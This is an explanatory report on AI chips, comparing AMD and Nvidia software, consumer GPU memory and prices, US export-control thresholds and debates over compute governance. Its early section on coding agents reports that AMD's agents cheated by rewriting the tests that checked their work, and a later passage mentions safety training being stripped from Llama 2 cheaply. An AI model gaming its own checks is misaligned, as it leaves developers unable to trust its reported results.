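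AMD has not yet matched CUDA in reliability. Changes to vLLM must pass automatic tests before developers can make them. Shan and colleagues report that AMD missed its July target of running at least 90% of the tests that protect Nvidia's version, partly because managers moved computers away from the team. Nvidia has more than ten times as much stable hardware for developing its own software as AMD has.

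AI coding agents may reduce Nvidia's advantage by writing and tuning kernels, which used to need large teams of specialists. AMD's agent sped up one model by about 22%. AMD's developers had to stop agents from cheating in ways such as rewriting the tests that checked their work. An agent needs GPUs to test its code, so AMD's shortage of hardware slows this work too.

All of this evidence concerns data-centre GPUs. It is a good reason for a large company to consider AMD, but a student can learn little from it about how well a Radeon card will run code downloaded from a research paper.

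### What fits on a 24 GB card

Memory usually limits what someone can do with a consumer card. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 both have 24 GB. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB in 16-bit form, so it runs on either card and leaves 10 GB for the key-value cache and other working data.

Training all of the weights takes far more. The software must store a gradient, or correction, for each weight. Adam, the most common training method, also keeps two running averages per weight, usually in 32 bits:

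```
weights, 16-bit:           7 billion × 2 bytes     = 14 GB
gradients, 16-bit:         7 billion × 2 bytes     = 14 GB
running averages, 32-bit:  7 billion × 2 × 4 bytes = 56 GB
total                                              = 84 GB
```

Each layer's intermediate results also take up memory, so the job would not fit even on an H100 without memory-saving methods.

Adapting the model takes much less memory. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 3.5 GB. The developer can freeze these weights and train small extra matrices beside them, a method called LoRA. A typical weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. Two thin matrices, of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, have only 131,072 entries between them, and their product is a correction of the full size. With four such pairs in each of 32 layers, the developer trains 16.8 million numbers in total. At 16 bytes each, including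 gradients and running averages, they need about 0.3 GB. This leaves about 20 GB on the card for intermediate results.

Training all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model in this way would take ten times the memory, or 840 GB. Even at 4 bits, that model is 11 GB too large for the card. Two cards can hold it and leave 13 GB for a key-value cache of at most about 39,000 tokens. If each card takes half the layers, the first sends the second only about 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, per token, so a slow connection hardly matters, though training moves much more data between the cards.

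### Price and performance

The RTX 5090 and the B200 are from the same Nvidia generation. The table compares them with the older H100. The data-centre prices are the approximate ones used earlier for custom chips and may have changed in 2026.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 list, about $9,400 in US shops in October 2026 | about $25,000 | about $35,000 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | about 420 | 989 | about 2,250 |
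| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | about 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | about 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs, each direction | 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Speed per dollar, billion FLOP/s | 210 at list price, 45 at October's price | 40 | 64 |

At list price, the RTX 5090 gives more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the B200. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank report from before the price rises, similarly put the advantage of high-end consumer cards at three to six times. But at October's price, the B200 gives about 40% more arithmetic per dollar than the RTX 5090.

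The GPUs are only part of the cost of a machine. In 2020 George priced two similar four-GPU machines for a university. The one with consumer parts cost $7,845 and the one with server parts cost $22,615, but the GPUs accounted for only about a third of the difference. Buyers also can't purchase part of a B200, so someone with $3,000 to spend can buy a smaller GeForce card but no data-centre GPU.

The slow link is the consumer card's main weakness for large training jobs. When two chips split a matrix multiplication as in the earlier example, the shared dimension must exceed about 4,400 on H100s, or about 13,100 on RTX 5090s, before arithmetic takes longer than sending data. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

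### Measured comparisons

Companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for the two most detailed recent tests. io.net, which rents out computing power from many owners' GPUs, published one in 2025. Peck's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* reports that clusters of four RTX 4090s generated 62–78% as much text as H100 hardware at about half the cost. The H100s used less energy per token and responded faster, beginning 99% of answers within 55 milliseconds. The consumer clusters suited work that could wait 200–500 milliseconds.

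Four RTX 4090s have about a third more peak speed than one H100. If the study compared them with a single H100, the cluster lost much of its speed to its software and the links between its GPUs. The cost advantage also depends on 2025 prices.

In *Professional vs. Consumer GPUs*, Dell, which sells workstations, compared the RTX 5090 with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, took up about 75 GB. The workstation card generated 22 tokens per second, compared with only 1.2 for the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 was slower because it had to fetch much of the model from the computer's main memory.

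Dell then compressed the model to about 26 GB, mostly with 2-bit weights, so that it fitted on the RTX 5090. The card generated 73 tokens per second in a short chat, but only 1.4 when the testers gave it 32,000 tokens of program code. The key-value cache caused the slowdown. By the earlier figures for a model of this size, the cache would take nearly 11 GB, bringing the total to about 37 GB, more than the card's 32 GB of memory.

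Dell also asked both versions how long 30 shirts take to dry in the sun if three shirts take three hours. The 2-bit model answered 30 hours and the 8-bit model answered three, but a single question is weak evidence about quality. Dell chose a model too large for the consumer card and did not try two RTX 5090s, which could have held it at 4 bits. The tests are good evidence of what happens when a model doesn't fit in a card's memory, but they are a poor guide to which card most people should buy.

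### Nvidia's driver licence

Nvidia also discourages companies from putting its cheaper cards in data centres. Around the turn of 2018 it added a clause to the licence for the GeForce and Titan drivers, as The Register (2018) reported. The clause states that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Another clause in the GeForce licence forbids customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting services. The restrictions apply to the driver, not the card, but a card is of little use for machine learning without its driver.

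Nvidia justified the clause by saying it had not built these cards for data centres. According to DatacenterDynamics, many critics saw it as a way to make customers buy the similar but more expensive server line. Both explanations could be true. Consumer cards have slower links, and a large server room full of them would need cooling that their makers did not plan for, but Nvidia also earns much more from a data-centre GPU.

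The clause leaves room for interpretation. George called Nvidia's definitions intentionally vague and concluded that a small university laboratory could use GeForce cards, but that larger clusters should use server GPUs. Some consumer cards are still rented out despite the clause, as io.net's study shows. It is less clear how the clause applies to a network of cards in many owners' buildings.

The licence changes nothing for an individual, since a desktop computer at home is not a data centre. It mainly affects what large cloud companies offer, and it helps Nvidia charge businesses and hobbyists different prices for related chips.

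### Shortages, rental and Macs

Factories that make memory for video cards have shifted production to the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips, which earns them more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. The price of the RTX 5090 in the United States shows the effect:

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 (list price) | $1,999 |
| Start of September 2026 | $5,090 |
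| October 2026 | $9,400 |
| November 2026 | about $6,700 |

The September price comes from TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) and the October price from TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). The November figure applies the 236% premium over list price in TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026) to the US list price, so it is a rough estimate. Graphics card prices in general still rose by an average of 6% that month across ten markets.

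Cheaper cards are a poor alternative. The RTX 5080 cost about $2,200 in the United States in October, more than twice its list price, and has only 16 GB of memory. A 24 GB version was rumoured for January 2027, but TechRadar reports that Nvidia has probably delayed it. AMD's card prices were rising even faster than Nvidia's. Supply of the RTX 5090 is also uncertain. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reports an unnamed card maker's claim that it could not place an order for more of the chips, though Nvidia denies that it has discontinued the card.

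Higher card prices make renting more attractive. If a cloud company charges $3 an hour for an H100, which is more than twice as fast as an RTX 5090, the 5090's list price would pay for 28 days of continuous use, and its October price would pay for about 130 days. Someone who trains models a few evenings a week would take years to use that 130 days of computing time. But someone who buys a card can resell it, keep private data at home and leave experiments running without worrying about hourly charges.

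Renting also weakens the advantage GPUs get from being sold in shops. A customer who rents by the hour can try a TPU almost as easily as an Nvidia GPU, if the software works. If TorchTPU performs as Google claims, cloud customers are the most likely to switch.

People who want to run models at home can also buy a Mac, whose unified memory can hold models too large for any GeForce card. CUDA does not run on Apple's chips, so Mac users depend on MLX and on PyTorch's support for Apple hardware. MLX runs on the Mac's GPU, so they are usually still using a GPU rather than a specialised chip.

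## Which chips the law counts as AI chips

US export rules apply the same tests to specialised and general-purpose chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, judges a chip by its peak speed, its speed per square millimetre and whether its maker intends it for data centres. Entry 3A090 of the bureau's control list sets out these tests and covers GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and custom chips. The entry does not use the term "AI chip". In a November 2026 notice, BIS calls the chips "super intelligence (SI) chips".

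BIS created the current categories in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The full text of the entry is in the agency's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

### Total processing performance

A chip's score is its total processing performance (TPP):

```
TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits
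```

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do on most datasheets. The entry adds four rules:

- Exporters use the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure.
- If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest score counts.
- Speeds that assume sparsity do not count, which rules out Nvidia's figure of 3,958 trillion for the H100.
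- If a chip has several processing units, their scores add up.

The H100's published speeds give these scores:

```
32-bit:     67 × 32 =  2,144
16-bit:    989 × 16 = 15,824
 8-bit:  1,979 ×  8 = 15,832
```

The H100 therefore scores about 15,800.

Multiplying by the number of bits removes most of the apparent gain from shorter numbers. Google's TPU 8t scores 12,600 × 4 = 50,400 and Ironwood scores 4,614 × 8 ≈ 36,900, so by this measure the newer chip is only 1.4 times as fast.

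### Performance density

Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the type in modern chips, count towards the area. The H100 and the older V100 each have a little over 800 square millimetres of silicon, but the H100's density is about 19 and the V100's is about 2.5.

Without a density test, a designer could divide a fast chip into several slower ones and sell them together. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would score about 1,980 and have the same density as the original, so BIS would still control it. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each would score just under 1,600, the lowest score the entry covers, so BIS would not control them.

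A designer can also lower the density by switching off part of a large chip, since the unused circuits still count as area.

### The thresholds

The entry has two categories for processors, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The second is for somewhat slower or less dense chips.

| TPP | Performance density | Chip designed or marketed for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a | 3A090.a, but licence exceptions are available |
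| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | not covered |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, licence exceptions available | not covered |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3A090.b, licence exceptions available | not covered |
| anything lower | | not covered | not covered |

Two relevant licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), let an exporter ship a chip without applying for an ordinary licence. An exporter to China has to use NAC and notify BIS before shipping. IAPS notes that BIS grants NAC at its discretion.

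A computer is usually controlled if the chip inside it is, but a chip that is exempt because of its purpose does not make the computer controlled. In 2024 the Commerce Department made clear that the limits on chips for China also apply to laptops containing them, according to Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri*.

Exporters need a licence to send these chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest rules apply to Macau and Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers sales to the foreign offices of companies headquartered there. For example, an exporter needs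 a licence to sell an H100 to a Chinese company's office even in a country where sales to other buyers need none.

### The scores of ten chips

The table applies the entry to chips from the earlier sections.

| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | For data centres? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12,600 (4-bit) | 50,400 | yes | licence |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 36,000 | yes | licence |
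| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,800 | yes | licence |
| Tesla AI5 | 1,700–4,600 (8-bit, estimate) | 13,600–36,800 | probably | probably licence |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | about 420 (16-bit) | 6,700 | no | licence exceptions |
| Tesla D1 | 362 (16-bit) | 5,800 | yes | licence |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | about 330 (16-bit) | 5,300 | no | licence exceptions |
| Nvidia V100 | 125 (16-bit) | 2,000 | yes | not covered |
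| Tesla AI4 | 216–576 (8-bit, estimate) | 1,700–4,600 | no | not covered |
| Apple M5 Ultra | not published | unknown | no | not covered, or licence exceptions |

The RTX 5090 scores higher than Dojo's D1 chip, but only the D1 needs an ordinary licence for export to China, because Nvidia did not design the RTX 5090 for data centres. The V100 is a data-centre chip, but it does not need a licence because its score is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

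AI5's classification is more certain than its score. At 8 bits, a chip needs 600 trillion operations per second to score 4,800, and even the lowest estimate for AI5 is nearly three times that. Elon Musk has said the chip will serve Tesla's training clusters as well as its robots, which makes it hard to argue that Tesla did not design it for data centres. AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars, scores below 4,800 on every estimate in the table, so its purpose exempts it.

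Apple gives the M5 Ultra's speed only relative to older chips. To reach a score of 4,800, its processing units together would need to do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The Neural Engine contributes little. Apple rates the M4's at 38 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of only 304.

### Chips for China after January 2026

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for data-centre chips going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score less than 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of bandwidth to their DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H100 is also under both limits, but the B200 exceeds them.

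The speed limit for this review is more than four times the 4,800 at which control begins, but the applicant has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must have enough of the chip, and its production for China must not take factory capacity from them.
- The chips going to China and Macau may have at most half the total TPP of the same model already shipped to customers in the United States.
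- An independent American laboratory must check each shipment's specifications, for which it can test a sample.
- The buyer must not be a military user, and it must screen the customers who use the chips remotely.

A firm that keeps most of its chips gains little from the 50% limit, which is half the number it has sold to American customers. Google has only recently begun to sell TPUs, so it has sold few there and its limit is low.

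The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s to use in China, but BIS will normally refuse the same chips for its data centre abroad.

The memory test covers bandwidth, which TPP ignores. But it counts only DRAM, so a chip with fast on-chip memory, like Groq's, could read data much faster than an H200 and still stay within the 6,500 GB/s limit.

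### Remote access after November 2026

A company can use a controlled chip without importing it by renting time in another country's data centre. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for covered chips going to any data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP in total (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

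The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit is about 750 H100s. By the scores above, that is about 330 B200s, 240 TPU 8ts or 2,300 RTX 4090s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked sites. Computing that only recommends products or content to users is exempt if the supplier files the required information with BIS. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

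The rule made several other changes:

- Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter files monthly reports.
- BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but which BIS never enforced.
- Two licence exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule are gone, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. A third, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, remains.

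Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives a similar account. Neither firm mentions a change to the thresholds in 3A090 or to the exceptions for consumer cards.

However, the rule narrows what those exceptions allow. According to National Law Review, it covers all processors in 3A090, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions where it applies unless BIS provides otherwise. An RTX 4090 scores over 4,800, so it is in 3A090 even though Nvidia sells it for gaming. An exporter who knows that a shipment of these cards is going to a data centre above the 12-million limit can no longer rely on their being sold for gaming. A card that scores below 4,800 is not in 3A090, so the new rule does not cover it.

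### The case for a line drawn by purpose

The rules include a purpose test, which keeps many ordinary products from needing a licence. An RTX 4090 has about 609 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 8.7. Smaller cards of the same generation have similar densities, so without the test BIS would control every one at least a third as fast as the RTX 4090. Gamers, students and small laboratories in dozens of countries would be buying goods that need a licence, and many car computers and workstations would need one too.

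Purely technical limits also encourage companies to design chips that fall just short of them. The first controls, in October 2022, were based partly on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later BIS replaced link speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. Nvidia then made more versions for China, including the H20 for data centres and the RTX 4090D for gamers.

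To bring the RTX 4090D below 4,800, its designer had to cut only about 9% of the original card's speed. A data-centre chip needs larger cuts because it also has to meet the density limits. In both cases, the designer knows the exact target in advance.

BIS can still restrict individual chips designed to meet its published limits. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips in April 2025. These chips included the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet those limits.

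IAPS considered replacing the purpose test with a technical definition but recommended keeping the test for now, because no proposed definition was robust enough against redesign. IAPS wants BIS to look for a better definition, and finding one would remove this reason for keeping the test.

### The case against it

Entry 3A090 does not define "designed or marketed", so BIS has to judge the maker's intention from evidence such as product names, brochures and cooling systems. The maker controls most of this evidence and can change its marketing without changing the chip.

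The test also applies when a chip's maker sells it, not when someone uses it. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops have fitted consumer GPUs with more memory or rebuilt them to fit in servers. A converted card is in effect a data-centre product, though it was originally labelled as a consumer one. Nvidia's driver licence is only a contract and has no effect on the hardware.

Commercial incentives currently support the distinction between consumer and data-centre GPUs. Nvidia earns more when businesses buy data-centre GPUs, so it has reason to make consumer cards less suitable for large AI jobs. IAPS notes that Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, but that these incentives could reverse if such cards became the only products GPU makers could sell for AI in China.

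Some of these objections are weaker than they look, because a chip's purpose fully exempts it only if its total processing performance is below 4,800. A faster consumer card still needs a licence exception, which BIS can refuse. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which suggests it did not see the exception as an easy way to export the ordinary RTX 4090.

In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". BIS has since withdrawn that rule, but the same objection will apply again if the threshold stays fixed. The top GeForce card's score rose by about a quarter from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. After two more gains of that size, the successor to a card that now scores 3,100 would be above the 4,800 threshold.

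### Server processors

The entry's list of example chips includes GPUs, TPUs and many others, but not CPUs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs. But the list is not exhaustive, and the entry covers any processor that reaches the thresholds. Some CPUs now do, because their designers have added matrix circuits to the cores, much as Apple did with its GPUs.

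CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products during the Biden administration. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for the NAC exception, like the RTX 4090. Three Tachyum models appeared to need a full licence for export to China, as did Tesla's D1, which CSET classed with the CPUs.

CPU makers rarely publish a speed in operations per second, so an exporter has to calculate it from the number of cores, the operations each core does per cycle and the clock speed. The result can depend on which clock speed the exporter uses. A 64-core server processor whose cores each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle does 131,072 operations per cycle in all, the same as Google's first TPU.

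| Clock speed | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz (guaranteed) | 249 | 1,992 | not covered, if its density is below 3.2 |
| 2.9 GHz (all cores boosted) | 380 | 3,041 | 3A090.b, if its density is at least 1.6 |

The entry requires the highest theoretically possible speed, which favours the boosted figure, and CSET used that figure where it could. But CSET reported that BIS had given no specific guidance for CPUs.

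The law does not treat a server processor more leniently because of its purpose, since its maker sells it for data centres. Even if it is only used to run databases, it can need more paperwork than a gaming card that is faster at machine learning and scores just under 4,800.

According to CSET, exempting CPUs from export controls would give China more chips for inference and free its scarce AI chips for developing new models. Controlling them could push Chinese customers towards domestic processors and hurt American firms. Intel, for example, got 27% of its 2023 revenue from China. Intel and AMD could also sell versions with the matrix circuits disabled. Intel had already disabled a similar feature on its 2021 desktop chips, first through an update to the chips' internal code and later permanently in the hardware.

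Controls on CPUs are also harder to enforce at the factory. BIS had told factories to look for designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but few CPUs use that memory. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for its score, or the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit applies whether or not the chip has high-bandwidth memory, so it works better for CPUs.

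Designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries count as authorised if they agree to report to BIS through the factory. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Holland & Knight warns that designers from other countries, notably Israel, cannot be authorised and face immediate disruption under the November rule unless BIS has already approved them.

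### Desktop machines for AI work

The purpose test is about where a chip is meant to run, not what work it will do. A maker can therefore advertise a desktop computer for AI without the entry covering it, as long as its chip scores below 4,800 and the maker has not designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, is exempt as a desktop product. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 500 trillion without it, which gives a score of 2,000. If Nvidia marketed the same chip for servers, its category would depend on its density, which is the score divided by the silicon area. With up to about 338 square millimetres of silicon, the chip would fall into 3A090.a, the stricter category. Above that, up to 625 square millimetres, it would fall into 3A090.b.

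Nvidia's larger DGX Station is also a desktop machine, but it is easier to classify because its processor is a Blackwell data-centre chip that scores far above 4,800. The entry covers chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, so the chip's design is enough to rule out the consumer exceptions, however Nvidia markets the machine.

Apple sells the Mac Studio for use on a desk, but it also runs its own M-series chips in data centres. It is unclear from the text whether a firm designs a chip "for use in datacenters" when it sells the chip only in personal computers but also uses it in its own servers. If BIS decided that it does, the M5 Ultra would lose the exemption for scores below 4,800, and a score of 1,600 could be enough to bring a Mac under export controls.

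## The case for governing AI through chips, and the consumer GPU objection

Export controls limit who can buy fast chips. Some researchers want governments to go further and use chips to find out who is training the largest AI models, and to stop training runs that look too dangerous. They call this compute governance, where compute means the computing power used to train and run models.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for it in detail. Their argument rests on four premises:

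1. The most capable AI models need great amounts of compute.
2. Governments can detect, count and withhold the chips that supply it.
3. Only a few firms can make these chips.
4. Governments can regulate these chips and leave ordinary computer users alone.

If all four hold, chips are a better place to intervene than data, algorithms or models, which people can easily copy. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, also names computing power as one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing.

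The consumer GPU objection challenges the fourth premise. Gaming cards can also do AI work, so a rule either leaves them out and misses some of the world's AI computing power, or covers them and regulates hardware in people's homes.

### The need for compute

The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 640 years at full speed. Experiments show that a model's errors fall smoothly as its size, training data and compute grow together, so developers have good reason to keep spending.

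Better algorithms weaken this premise. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At that rate, three years after GPT-4, training a model to match it would take 24 years on one H100 instead of 640. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

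Sastry and colleagues reply that each year's most capable models will still need more compute than the previous year's, so a small number of developers will build them. This argument holds if the danger comes from the newest models, but not if it begins at a fixed level of ability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

Some dangerous models may also be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a model that helped design pathogens might need no more. Running or modifying a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance cannot reliably cover such cases and that governments need other policies for them.

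*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. One commenter suggests that a new kind of AI might need very little compute. The reply is that sudden improvements that use much less compute than leading models have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but weak evidence for a treaty that might have to last decades.

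### Detecting, counting and withholding chips

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and drew as much electricity as 250,000 households. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

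Plan A's designers are more optimistic. They estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from the size of data centres and the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% could still be about 300,000, more than the 200,000 GPUs in Colossus 1.

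Smuggling into China shows that large numbers of chips can already escape notice. Supporters of compute governance can answer that the draft treaty would require a register of every large group of chips, along with inspections, while export controls do not.

A regulator that finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are doing. Most data centres run both AI and other work, so the owner would have to report on customers' activity. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a writer who says he helped advise the US government on chip controls describes spending months looking for a method that would block only the riskiest uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluding that there probably isn't one. Sastry and colleagues hope that new technology will let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules, but they present this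 as a research problem.

Counting chips is easier than measuring what they can do, since a chip's speed depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using total processing performance, the score in the US export rules, and define an H100-equivalent as a score of 15,824. Total processing performance ignores memory, so they add a separate memory limit.

Chips are easier to withhold than ideas, because a chip can do only so much work at a time and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict an idea, the RSA encryption method, and failed.

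Critics worry that this power could be misused. Under Plan A, either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt work in data centres. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* objects that each country could then cripple the other's economy. Doing so would also damage the country that did it, which is some protection, but less if one economy depends on GPUs much more than the other. Sastry and colleagues also warn that hackers could take over remote shutdown systems and that governments could use them against dissent. These objections are strongest if governments can in fact control AI through chips, because otherwise they would not have this power to abuse.

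### The few firms that make the chips

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues cited Nvidia's share of more than 90% of the data-centre GPU market. More firms now design AI chips, although Nvidia still supplies most new AI computing power. Production has stayed concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A government that could track packaging and memory would therefore learn about nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

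Controls can also erode this advantage by giving the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues expected this, and Huawei already relies on separate factories. The advantage holds for now because Chinese firms still struggle to produce high-bandwidth memory, but it is weakest in China, the main target of American controls.

### How small a share of chips AI chips are

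Sastry and colleagues argue that rules for AI chips would leave almost all computing unaffected. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips (those made with 7-nanometre or finer processes) produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The share is larger when counted in wafers rather than chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used about 12% of the silicon wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes in 2025. The two figures also cover different years and processes. An H100 has many times as much silicon as a phone's main chip, so a small number of AI chips can use a large share of a factory's wafers.

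Limited chip-factory capacity affects ordinary users even without new rules. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying wafer supply is the bottleneck. AI chips and phone chips compete for the same wafers, much as data-centre and gaming GPUs compete for memory production.

The 1% figure also leaves the consumer GPU objection unanswered. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-centre chips and count gaming cards as ordinary chips, so their estimate doesn't measure how much AI work gaming cards could do. They acknowledge that a model could in principle be trained on linked gaming GPUs, and that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to separate. Training across separate sites has become more feasible since they wrote, but the largest successful run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex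 Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

### A forecast about consumer GPUs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) simulated three scenarios to estimate how many consumer GPUs Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 if they wanted as many as possible.

| Scenario | What the buyers do | How IAPS regards it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | import cards legally, without provoking tighter controls | likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on consumer GPUs stays the same |
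| Massive investment | spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market | implausible, but useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | import fewer cards legally and get others through illicit trade | the result of better policy |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. A high-end consumer card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, but was also much slower at training large models. The stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. It would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but not enough to keep up with the leading laboratories.

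The forecast runs to 2035, so events can test only parts of it so far.

Consumer GPUs' price advantage has shrunk or disappeared. By October 2026, an RTX 5090 in the United States cost more than a quarter as much as a B200 and gave less arithmetic per dollar, though prices in China may have been different.

IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to go from three times as fast as consumer GPUs in training to five times as fast by 2035. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is three times that of the RTX 4090, and the B200's is more than five times that of the RTX 5090. Peak speed is not the same as training speed, but the gap seems to be growing at least as fast as IAPS predicted.

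IAPS expected Chinese demand for consumer cards to depend mostly on the supply of Chinese chips, and also on smuggling and foreign cloud services. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips equals about 2 million RTX 4090s by export score. Since January 2026, Chinese firms have also been able to apply for licences to import Nvidia's H200. These options give buyers less reason to fill a data centre with gaming cards.

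There seems to be no public count of consumer GPUs in Chinese data centres, so we don't know how closely reality matches the baseline scenario. IAPS concluded from news reports that Chinese firms were already using such cards for small and moderate AI jobs. It recommended keeping the purpose test in the export rules, monitoring sales, and refusing exemptions for future cards that suit large AI jobs. The evidence since then supports that position. Consumer cards are a usable substitute, but other routes have offered Chinese developers more.

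### Models that run at home

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run one on a single card if the card has enough memory. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that, if trends held, open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos, two leading models from Anthropic, in 6 to 12 months. The full lag behind those models would be somewhat longer, because they already existed.

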